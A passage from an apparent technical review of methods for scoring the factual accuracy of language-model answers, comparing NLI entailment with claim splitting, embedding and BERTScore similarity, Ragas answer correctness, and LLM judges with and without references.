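An NLI model assigns one label to the whole hypothesis, however many claims it contains. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. If the reference confirms the stimulus but doesn't mention unemployment, the correct label is "neutral", and the supported half gets no credit. If the unemployment figure is wrong, the model may miss the error because the rest of the sentence matches the reference so well.

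Longer answers are less likely to be entailed because the reference must support every claim. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, the reference supports all the claims in a five-claim answer 59% of the time and in a twenty-claim answer 12% of the time. Length alone could explain why none of GPT-4's 100 answers got an entailment label, though Hasan suggests that GPT-4's training rewards confident answers over careful ones.

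The usual remedy is to have a language model split the answer into single claims and test each one separately. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) does this with a system called HallDetect. The system cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks, and tests every claim against all of them. A claim's score is the highest e from any chunk minus the highest c from any chunk. A claim the source doesn't mention scores near zero, and one the source contradicts scores below zero.

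HallDetect then combines the claims' scores with a geometric mean, which a single low score can reduce sharply. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a geometric mean of 0.26, which is low enough for HallDetect to flag the answer. The system also flags any answer containing a claim that scores zero or less.

On a set of news summaries, checking each whole summary against its whole article caught 52% of those with errors. HallDetect caught between 96% and 100%, depending on which language model split the claims. But only 58% to 64% of the summaries HallDetect flagged had errors, compared with 83% for the whole-summary check.

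In the version of this dataset that Sankararaman and colleagues used, 122 of 235 summaries had errors. That rate implies that HallDetect wrongly flagged 58% to 78% of the good summaries, while the simple check flagged about 11%. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.68, not far below HallDetect's 0.73 to 0.77. HallDetect is therefore useful for choosing which answers a person should read, but too strict for rejecting answers automatically.

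It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from splitting the claims. HallDetect also differs from the simple check in how it divides the source and pools the scores, and Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. Its best F1 on dialogue summaries was only 0.36.

Splitting also introduces errors. If a sentence about Albert Einstein becomes two claims and the second begins with "He", an NLI model can't link the pronoun to him. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that such pronouns are their system's main bottleneck because they cause false contradictions. Tran and colleagues check for these claims and put the missing name back. They also cite evidence that splitting text too finely can make fact-checking worse. A 2026 system they cite trains the splitter to suit the verifier, which raised fact-checking F1 by up to 6.24 points.

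### Models trained to check sources

Another approach is to train a model directly to decide whether a source supports a statement, a task usually called grounding. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* describes one such system, MiniCheck, which learns from artificial documents. GPT-4 writes pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, and a document containing both sentences is a positive example. Deleting one of them makes the document a negative example. The model therefore has to learn to combine evidence from different sentences, which ordinary NLI pairs rarely require.

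Such training can make up for a model's small size. Sankararaman and colleagues use a grounding model from Vectara, and their whole system has about 300 million parameters. On three of the *TRUE* datasets that the model hadn't trained on, it beat the best earlier results, which came from systems with about 11 billion parameters. It did less well on HaluBench, where its accuracy was 65.6%, compared with published results of 83.1% for Llama-3-8B and 87.9% for GPT-4o.

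The gains also depend on training the model for the specific task. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect errors while a language model is still writing a sentence. Ordinary NLI models learn from complete sentences, and a model trained on unfinished sentences beat comparable models by 5 to 14 F1 points. By the same logic, an evaluator scoring answers about epidemics might gain more from a few hundred labelled examples on that subject than from a larger general-purpose model.

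### Entailment compared with model-rated confidence

A simple alternative to an NLI model is to ask a language model how likely a claim is to be true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a filter that removes doubtful claims from answers.

Conformal factuality splits an answer into claims, scores them against a reference and deletes those that score below a threshold. It chooses the threshold using a set of calibration questions with labelled claims. For each question, it finds the lowest threshold at which all the surviving claims are true. It then picks a threshold high enough for the desired share of questions. With 50 questions and a target of 90%, this is the 46th lowest of the 50 thresholds. If new questions are like the calibration questions, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false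 claims.

Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of entailment score. Document-level entailment tests the claim against the whole reference. Conservative entailment tests it against each of the reference's sentences separately. The claim counts as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it, and as entailed only if none does and at least one supports it. Average entailment also works sentence by sentence, but ignores neutral results and averages the rest.

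Suppose the claim is that a scientist lived in Paris. Her biography has one sentence about her moving to Paris in 1990, another about her living in Rome from 1995, and others about her work. A model given only the Rome sentence may well label it a contradiction. Conservative entailment would then reject the claim, and average entailment would give a middling score. Document-level entailment has the best chance of judging the claim correctly, because the model is given both dates together.

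On biographies checked against Wikipedia pages, the entailment scores matched or beat the language models' confidence ratings, and document-level entailment did so most consistently. It also needed far less computing power. The paper reports that the language model gpt-oss-20b needs more than 100 times as much, but the paper's own estimates for the same number of tokens give about 29 times as much (1.44 × 10¹³ operations against 4.9 × 10¹¹), which is still a big difference for an evaluator with thousands of claims to check.

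On mathematics problems, confidence ratings kept more of the true claims than entailment scores did and left fewer answers empty, while the remaining claims were about as accurate. This is unsurprising, since checking a step in a proof often requires working it out, and an NLI model can only compare the step with the reference.

There are three reasons not to conclude that entailment is generally better than a judge. The language models in the main comparison had 8 billion parameters or fewer and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The document-level score also used a different NLI model from the sentence-level scores, one trained on long documents, so its advantage may come from the training. Finally, the labels favoured entailment, because the language model that assigned them, gpt-5-nano, was instructed to mark a claim false if the reference didn't support it well, even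 if the claim was true. On a sample of 200 claims, its labels matched those of each of two students about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time.

### Numbers and dates

A wrong number changes little of a text, so it is easy to miss. NLI models are fairly good at catching such errors. In Chen and Eger's tests, they usually scored a correct paraphrase higher than a near-copy with a wrong number. They are less reliable when the false claims are designed to be plausible. When Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with convincing false ones, the filtered answers quickly became less accurate. On mathematics problems, where a small change to a number can make a step wrong, accuracy fell rapidly even when only 10% of the claims were replaced.

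Numbers can also get lost before the NLI model is involved. For example, if an answer dates Bangladesh's deadliest dengue outbreak to 2019 instead of 2023 and the splitter drops the date, the remaining claim is true and the error goes undetected. Tran and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B kept only 83% of the names, dates and numbers when it split sentences from news text into claims. Checking for missing items and repairing the claims raised the share kept from 83% to 88% for Qwen3-8B, and from 84% to almost 100% for Gemini Flash.

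Training can help here too. VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions of Wikipedia pages, pairs each claim with two nearly identical passages, one that supports it and one that doesn't. A model can't tell the passages apart by their subject, so it has to learn to notice small differences such as a changed figure. The NLI model in Glover and colleagues' main tests was trained on VitaminC.

### Poor calibration

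A score is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often claims are supported, so that about 90% of the claims with an e of 0.9 are supported. Glover and colleagues note that NLI models are generally not well calibrated. Hasan's scoring uses labels instead of probabilities, which seems to avoid the problem but loses information about close calls. For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.45 for entailment and 0.40 for neutral gets 5 points, while one with the two reversed gets 3.

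Researchers usually use labelled examples to choose the threshold for flagging answers. Glover and colleagues did this separately for each of their six datasets, using examples that weren't in the final test. Choosing thresholds on the test data makes a detector look better than it is, and they learned that an earlier system's published results had relied on this.

A threshold may also stop working when the answers change. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to claims from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. When they added false claims to the test, they could restore the target accuracy by adding the same proportion to the calibration questions, but the filter then left many more answers empty. An evaluator who repeats Hasan's study with newer models should therefore label a fresh sample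 of answers before relying on an old threshold.

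## The similarity component: how close is the answer to the reference?

The similarity component is mainly useful for catching irrelevant answers, such as the remark about airline safety that would earn half marks for entailment. Its main weakness is that a false answer can be almost identical to the reference.

### Cosine similarity

Hasan's embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces a list of 384 numbers for any text, long or short. If a is the list for the answer and r the list for the reference, their similarity is

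cos(a, r) = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a₃₈₄r₃₈₄) / (‖a‖ · ‖r‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow that the list a defines, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

Cosine similarity, unlike entailment, gives the same score when the answer and the reference are swapped. It therefore can't distinguish an answer that leaves something out from one that adds something.

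### BERTScore

A sentence embedding squeezes a whole text into one list. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed comparing the texts token by token instead. Their metric gives every token its own embedding, which also depends on the words around it. It then pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the answer and averages these best matches to get recall. Doing the same from the answer's side gives precision:

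R = (1/|r|) · Σ (best cosine for each reference token)

P = (1/|a|) · Σ (best cosine for each answer token)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

|r| and |a| are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. This copes with paraphrase much better than counting shared words does. For the reference "people like foreign cars", the word-counting metric BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars".

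Averaging also makes errors hard to see. Suppose the reference is "Mosquitoes spread dengue" and the answer is "Ticks spread dengue". If "ticks" and "mosquitoes" have a cosine of 0.8 and the other two words match perfectly, recall and precision are both 0.93, although the answer is wrong. In a sentence of 30 words, the same mistake would lower both scores by less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues offer an option to give rare words more weight, which helps a little because the decisive word in an answer is often rare.

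Even unrelated sentences get fairly high scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a baseline b from a million random pairs of sentences and rescale each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.8, for example, 0.93 becomes 0.65. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the order of the answers. Sentence cosines can have a similarly narrow range, so evaluators often rescale them too before adding them to other components.

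### Why a false answer can look so similar

Embedding models learn what words mean from the words that surround them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes these models' errors with negation and antonyms to this. "Withhold" and "administer" both appear near drugs, doses and patients, so they get similar embeddings although they are opposites. Two years, two cities or two politicians should also get similar embeddings for this reason.

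*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) includes two sentences that give opposite instructions but have a cosine similarity of 0.96. One begins "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and the other begins with "Administer" instead. Following the wrong one could harm a patient.

A correct paraphrase can score lower than a negated copy of the reference. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had given a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. When Cao compared the first headline with its negation and with the paraphrase, eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score, and the ninth scored them equally.

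Cao repeated the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs with human ratings. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent with some important difference, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner about 52% of the time. For pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer 77% of the time. So the models scored a negation like a moderately important change, even though it reverses the meaning. Cao points out that the human rating scale itself mostly reflects topic, since two sentences on the same topic that aren't equivalent already get 0.2.

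Some changes in meaning may be even harder to detect than negation. Frias tested a check in a working software system that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60, but all 56 instructions with a changed meaning scored above 0.83, so it caught none of them. Changed quantities were among the hardest to detect. The cosine's AUROC for distinguishing them from faithful rewrites was 0.16 on one set of examples and 0.07 on another, which means that an instruction with the wrong quantity usually scored closer to the original than a correct rewrite did.

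This happens because a person who changes a quantity usually leaves the rest of the sentence alone, while a person who paraphrases replaces most of the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words, the two best of nine embedding set-ups distinguished them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. Embeddings therefore contain some information about meaning, but differences in wording can obscure it. The test was small, with only ten pairs of each kind, all labelled by Frias alone. *Sentence Smith* (2025) also suggests that the problem is serious but not universal, since embedding models failed on 29% of its negated sentences.

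A metric that only counts words ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "The nurse infected the patient" from "The patient infected the nurse." BERTScore is more likely to distinguish them because each token's embedding depends on its context. Zhang and colleagues found it more robust than other metrics on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

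### Agreement with a reference and agreement between models

Hasan reports how similar each model's answers are to the reference and how similar they are to the other models' answers, which measures agreement. Only the first enters the HFS:

| Model | Similarity to the reference | Similarity to the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.751 | 0.745 |
| Llama-3 | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4 | 0.701 | 0.707 |
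| Gemini Pro | 0.672 | 0.711 |

The models' rankings by agreement and by similarity to the reference differ, although Hasan describes them as the same. Gemini Pro is second on agreement and last on similarity, and Llama-3 is the other way round. Three of the six pairs of models change order, so Kendall's tau between the rankings is zero.

Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time by chance. They agreed substantially more often than that, especially when the models were accurate, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models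 that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Agreement among models can still help an evaluator find faults in the references. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical exam questions. All twelve missed 107 of them, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the official answers to the 107 questions and judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Doctors haven't confirmed this, but a question is a good one for a person to check when most models agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

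An evaluator can also measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, had a model answer each question ten times and measured how spread out the ten embeddings were. A model that is guessing tends to give answers with different meanings, so a wide spread suggests an error. Their formula gives weight only to pairs of answers that are nearly identical. At its best setting, with embeddings scaled to length 1, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.37, while one at 0.95 gets less than 0.01.

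The method had an average AUROC of 0.793 across six older models and five sets of questions, about the same as methods that use an NLI model to compare the answers. It works without a reference, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, which a comparison with a reference might catch.

### A test on plausible errors

The strongest evidence against using similarity comes from Sinha's study, in which a combination of three scores flagged every correct answer in HaluEval. The embedding score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the most similar source document, so a high score should indicate an error.

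Sinha set the thresholds by conformal calibration, using only answers known to be wrong. With 600 of them and a target of catching 95%, the method sorts their scores and takes the 31st lowest as the threshold. It then flags every new answer that scores at least that high. If the new wrong answers resemble the 600, this catches about 95% of them. The method does not limit how many correct answers it also flags, which is what Sinha wanted to measure.

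The results for the mix of three scores depended heavily on where the errors came from:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers taken from other questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |

On Natural Questions, wrong answers had an average score of 0.49 and correct ones 0.11, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. To catch 95% of the wrong answers, the threshold had to drop from 0.47 to 0.06, which was lower than the score of any correct answer.

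Sinha then tried other methods on HaluEval. The last column below is the share of wrong answers caught minus the share of correct answers flagged. Flagging answers at random would give about zero.

| Method | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94% | 100% | −6 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 95% | 100% | −5 |
| Two NLI models combined | 93% | 57% | +36 |
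| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% | +60 |

The judge caught fewer errors, so Sinha made the comparison fairer by relaxing the embedding threshold until it also caught about 67% of the wrong answers. Sinha estimated that the relaxed threshold would still flag about 78% of the correct answers, which is worse than flagging two thirds of all answers at random.

Sinha concludes that embeddings and NLI both fail because both measure semantic similarity. The NLI results don't really support this. The combined NLI models did far better than any of the embeddings, though their false positive rate of 57% is still too high for most uses. The choice of NLI model also matters a great deal, since the one in the HFS, bart-large-mnli, flagged 100% of the correct answers when Sinha used it alone. Replacing that model might improve the HFS more than replacing the embedding model.

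### How far the result generalises

ChatGPT produced the HaluEval errors on request, although Sinha calls them real hallucinations. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a source passage, and told it to write an answer that sounded plausible but was false. It did this in two ways, then picked the more plausible result. In one example, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". The errors were therefore designed to fit the source, which makes them about the hardest case for a similarity score.

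The design may also explain why embeddings did worse than chance. The instructions allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers in HaluEval tend to be longer. A longer answer usually has more in common with a source document than a bare name does, so it can look better supported.

The results on RAGTruth are more worrying, because its errors come from six models doing ordinary tasks such as summarising. The mix flagged 88% of the correct answers, only slightly better than the 95% expected from random flagging. The sample had only 65 correct answers, but even the low end of Sinha's margin of error is 77%. The WikiBio figure is much less certain, since only about 19 of its 238 texts are correct.

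Sinha also argues that similarity will become less useful as models improve, because better models make subtler mistakes. In a sample of 30 texts from each dataset, 73% of GPT-3's errors were invented facts that the source didn't mention, while 87% of ChatGPT's were slight rewordings or faulty inferences. The trend may be real, but this comparison can't establish it because ChatGPT had instructions to be subtle and GPT-3 didn't.

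Finally, all these tests compared answers with source documents. Comparing a short answer with a short reference answer is easier, because there is less shared text to obscure the difference between them.

### Ragas answer correctness

Ragas, a widely used toolkit for evaluating language model applications, includes a hybrid score that makes this second kind of comparison. Ragas' *Answer Correctness* describes it as a weighted average of factual overlap and similarity. According to Ragas' *Metrics*, the default weights are 0.75 and 0.25:

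score = 0.75 · F1 + 0.25 · similarity

To calculate F1, the metric sorts statements into three groups: those in both the answer and the reference (TP), those only in the answer (FP) and those only in the reference (FN). Then

F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 · (FP + FN))

In the documentation's example, the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer is "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". The year is in both, Spain is only in the answer, and Germany is only in the reference. F1 is therefore 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5.

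The two sentences are nearly identical, so suppose their similarity is 0.9. The score is then 0.375 + 0.225 = 0.6, which is 0.1 higher than F1 alone would give this false answer. Similarity raises the score whenever it is higher than F1, as it usually is for a wrong answer on the right topic. If the answer also got the year wrong, F1 would be zero, but with the same similarity the score would still be 0.225.

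The similarity component can also lower a correct answer's score. In another example from the documentation, the answer dates the first Super Bowl to "Jan 15, 1967", the reference gives "January 15, 1967", and the answer scores 0.95. If the facts match completely and the default weights apply, the similarity must have been 0.8, so the abbreviation alone lowered the score by 0.05.

The formula resembles a simplified HFS, but for its larger part a prompted language model sorts statements into three groups, whereas the HFS uses an NLI classifier. The Ragas score is therefore mostly a judge rating, though the judge works from a reference and counts individual statements. F1 also already penalises missing facts, so similarity can add little.

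*AlignCheck* (Aghaebrahimian, 2025) uses similarity more cautiously, to compare only part of each fact. It breaks texts into facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Einstein, "was born in" and Germany. The subject and object must match exactly, and BERTScore measures only how close the relations are. "Came from" could therefore earn partial credit, but replacing Germany with Spain would not count as a match. The metric could still score opposite relations, such as "withheld" and "administered", as similar. Its accuracy in practice is also unclear, because Aghaebrahimian used it to rank summarisation models without comparing its scores with human labels.

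### The case for keeping similarity

Similarity scores are cheap and repeatable. An embedding model can run on an ordinary computer, and the same version gives the same text the same score every time. A judge's ratings may drift, because companies can change the models behind their online services without notice. Cost is a weaker argument for similarity than it used to be, though. Sinha paid about two cents for GPT-4o-mini to judge 200 answers.

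There is also good evidence that similarity can separate right answers from wrong ones when nobody has designed the errors to be subtle. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from their exam questions and had the models answer in their own words. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compared the answers with the official ones, and a veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. They also measured each answer's similarity to the official one with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model that Hasan used. Similarity averaged 0.70 for answers the judge accepted and 0.28 for those it rejected, and the AUROC was 0.87.

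The official answers averaged 3.4 words, so a wrong answer usually named a different disease or drug and shared little with the right one. In a second task, the models had to reconstruct exam questions averaging 82 words, and the AUROC fell to 0.73. The second result is probably a better guide to the HFS, because the HFS compares answers with passages.

However, embeddings don't always beat simpler methods. *The Illusion of Progress* compared several metrics with a judge's verdicts on general-knowledge questions. BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama's answers and 0.73 for Mistral's, while ROUGE, which only counts shared words, reached 0.88 and 0.83. In a slightly different set-up, answer length alone reached 0.67 and 0.69, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Similarity scores may therefore partly measure length.

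The evidence is strongest for detecting off-topic answers. Sinha's perfect result on Natural Questions came from answers that belonged to other questions. In the HFS, the similarity component would fix the problem with the remark about airline safety. The remark's entailment score of 0.5 contributes 0.25, and a similarity of 0.05 would add only 0.015. GPT-4's real answers get less for entailment (0.155) but 0.21 for similarity, so they score higher, 0.365 to 0.265, before any judge's rating is added.

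Similarity is less reliable at detecting missing details. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that GPT-4's answer about the symptoms of COVID-19 had a similarity of 0.68, although it was vague and left out most of the specific symptoms. Gemini's answer named more of them and agreed with official guidance, but its similarity was only 0.52. The study also found that 15% of Gemini's answers, 38% of GPT-4's and 65% of Claude's combined high similarity with factual contradictions.

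These findings support giving similarity a small weight alongside a component that checks the facts, and some evidence suggests that combining BERTScore with NLI works better than using either alone. Before choosing the weight, an evaluator can take some correct answers and compare each one's similarity score with the scores of two wrong answers, a copy with a name or number changed and the answer to a different question. If the score falls only for the answer to a different question, it is measuring topic and should count little toward accuracy.

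## The judge component: asking another model to rate the answer

A judge model can give a low score to an answer that copies the reference almost word for word but changes a year, the kind of error that similarity scores miss. However, its ratings depend heavily on the set-up, above all on whether it gets a reference.

### The parts of a judge

To set up a judge, an evaluator writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer and a rubric that explains what each score means. The evaluator also chooses a scale, decides whether to include a reference answer, and picks a way to turn the judge's reply into a number.

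*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes two rubrics, both scored from 1 to 5, which show that giving the judge a reference changes its task from rating accuracy to rating agreement with a text. Without a reference, 1 means the answer states a clear falsehood as fact, 3 means it mixes correct and incorrect claims, and 5 means it is fully truthful. With a reference, 1 means the answer contradicts the reference and 5 means it is fully consistent with it.

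A rubric also has to suit the task. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested judges on texts from the travel company Expedia. Using their rubric, the judge checked the facts, the adjectives, any outside knowledge and the tone against the source. The rubric worked badly for property descriptions because it penalised expressive adjectives, which the model that wrote the descriptions was allowed to use.

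The simplest way to turn a judge's rating into a score is to rescale it. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a metric from Ragas in which the judge rates an answer 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact agreement with the reference. The metric divides the rating by 4, repeats this with the texts in a different order, and averages the two results. For example, ratings of 4 and 2 give a score of 0.75.

A single rating hides how close the decision was. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 4, and another answer a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4. If the judge picks the more likely score, both answers get a 3. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using the expected value instead, which is 3.45 for the first answer and 3.10 for the second. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better than single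 ratings.

Reading the probabilities directly works only if the judge gives its score immediately. If it writes its reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasons it happened to write. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this by running the judge several times and counting how often it gives each score.

### How three formats score the same answer

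Suppose an answer about dengue makes four claims: a virus causes it, *Aedes* mosquitoes spread it, it can cause a high fever, and antibiotics cure it. The first three are true and the last is false. The common formats score it differently:

| Format | Judge's reply | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 3, for a mixture of true and false claims | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 5, by a judge that treats the cure as the main point | 2 | 0.25 |
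| Three-way verdict (0, 0.5 or 1) | Partly correct | 0.50 |
| Fraction of claims supported | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The judge's rating has a weight of 0.2 in the HFS, so a rating of 0.75 instead of 0.25 raises the final score by 0.1. That is nearly twice Mistral-7B's lead over Llama-3 in Hasan's study.

A holistic rating can reflect how serious an error is, but the evaluator has little control over how the judge weighs it. A three-way verdict is easier to apply consistently, but it gives an answer with one true claim in four the same 0.5 as the dengue answer. The fraction of supported claims is the easiest to check, because a reader can see which claim failed. But it counts every claim equally, so padding an answer with true claims raises its score. Two more true claims would raise the dengue answer's score to 0.83, even though its advice about antibiotics would be just as dangerous.

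Single claims are also easier to judge. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that, in a test with 500 facts, a judge correctly judged 92% of individual facts in short answers and 94% in long ones.

*Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate claims but weights them differently. A language model splits the reference into points worth 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor), and the judge gives the answer 1, 0.5 or 0 for each. Suppose the dengue reference has points for the virus (1), the mosquitoes (2), the fever (1) and the fact that no drug cures the disease (3). An answer that covers the first three gets 4/7, or 0.57. Contradicting the fourth carries a separate penalty of 3/7, or 0.43.

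Across ten tasks with long answers, the weighted points agreed with a ranking of the answers better than a three-level holistic rating did on all ten, and better than a five-level rating did on nine. But GPT-4o produced the ranking, so these results show agreement between model judgments and aren't direct evidence of accuracy. The five-level rating agreed with the ranking better than the three-level one on six tasks and worse on three, so a finer scale isn't always better.

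A judge's overall rating can fall much faster than the fraction of correct claims. Jing and colleagues took 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced one sentence at a time with a subtly false version. GPT-4's average rating fell from 4.90 to 3.23 after one replacement and 2.26 after two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the last two ratings are 0.56 and 0.32, while the fractions of correct sentences would be 0.8 and 0.6.

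### Judging with a reference and from memory

Without a reference, a judge model can only rate an answer using what it learned in training. If it learned the same misconception as the answering model, it will probably rate the mistake as correct. If its training covered little of the subject, its rating has to depend on how plausible the answer sounds.

The clearest measurement of this uses a recent model. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had six systems answer 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. They could calculate the right answers from 45,441 experimental records, so they didn't need human graders. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges then graded them with the calculated answer, with the passages and query results the answering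 system had retrieved, or with no extra material:

| Judge | Extra material | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
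| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

Qwen3-14B with a reference judged answers better than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 without one. Simple accuracy would make Claude's performance without a reference look better than it was, because most of the answers were wrong. Its verdicts were right 84.9% of the time, but a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time.

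The retrieved passages barely helped Claude because most of the questions were about many papers at once, and Claude can't work out the median of several hundred results from eight passages. Even on questions about a single paper, Claude accepted 30% of the wrong answers when it had the passages. A paper often reports several devices, and a wrong answer can give a figure that the paper reports for a different device.

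When Claude was given the retrieved material, its errors nearly cancelled out. It rejected about 310 correct answers and accepted about 320 wrong ones, so it estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, compared with the true 20.4%. An evaluator who checked only that average would think the judge was excellent. Claude also ranked the six systems almost correctly, reversing one pair out of 15. Qwen3-14B without extra material reversed seven pairs and ranked first a system that had no access to sources and answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly.

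Passages help much more when they contain the answer. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judge models true claims based on Wikipedia and copies of those claims with a changed number. Without a reference, a majority of the judges accepted 42.7% of the altered claims and only 58.1% of the true ones. With the relevant evidence, a majority accepted none of the altered claims and all of the true ones. This is close to the best case, because the evidence directly contradicted each altered number.

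The results on scientific claims were mixed when the evidence came from a simple keyword search instead of being hand-picked. The share of false claims that a majority of judges accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 33%. The search often missed the relevant sentence, so the judges rejected true claims that looked unsupported.

Other recent tests also found that judges do poorly from memory and well with an answer key or grading guide. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 200 free-text answers without references and got 56% of its verdicts right, where guessing would give 50%. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement between a human annotator and a judge that used a detailed grading guide to sort answers to factual questions into categories such as "incorrect" or "refused". In *AMA-Bench* (2026), the judge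 had a reference answer, and its verdicts matched human labels 92.7% of the time.

Legal answers are harder to grade, and when judges err, they are often too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's grades with those of people who had the official answers. They agreed on 88.3% of cases. The judge failed an answer that people passed in 10.8% of cases, and passed one that people failed in 0.9%. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), human annotators accepted "one small step for man" as Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon, but the judges rejected it because the reference had "a man".

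A reference adds little if the judge already has enough information to rate the answer. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rate translations. The judge had the original text, and adding a reference translation changed the correlation between its ratings and human ratings by less than 0.07. A reference can even make judges less accurate when the error lies in the claim's own logic. When false claims contradicted themselves, Zhou and Lin's judges accepted 1.3% of them without a reference and 13.8% with one.

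### When a judge ignores the reference

A judge may not use the reference it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and told the judges to grade by the reference provided. A false answer that matched the new reference should therefore have passed.

On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The most common error was rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. When Lee and colleagues instead used a judge's own mistaken answer as the reference, that judge's accuracy hardly fell. This suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on what they had learned in training when it conflicted with the reference.

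Extra instructions, examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem, but models trained to reason before answering did much better. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%.

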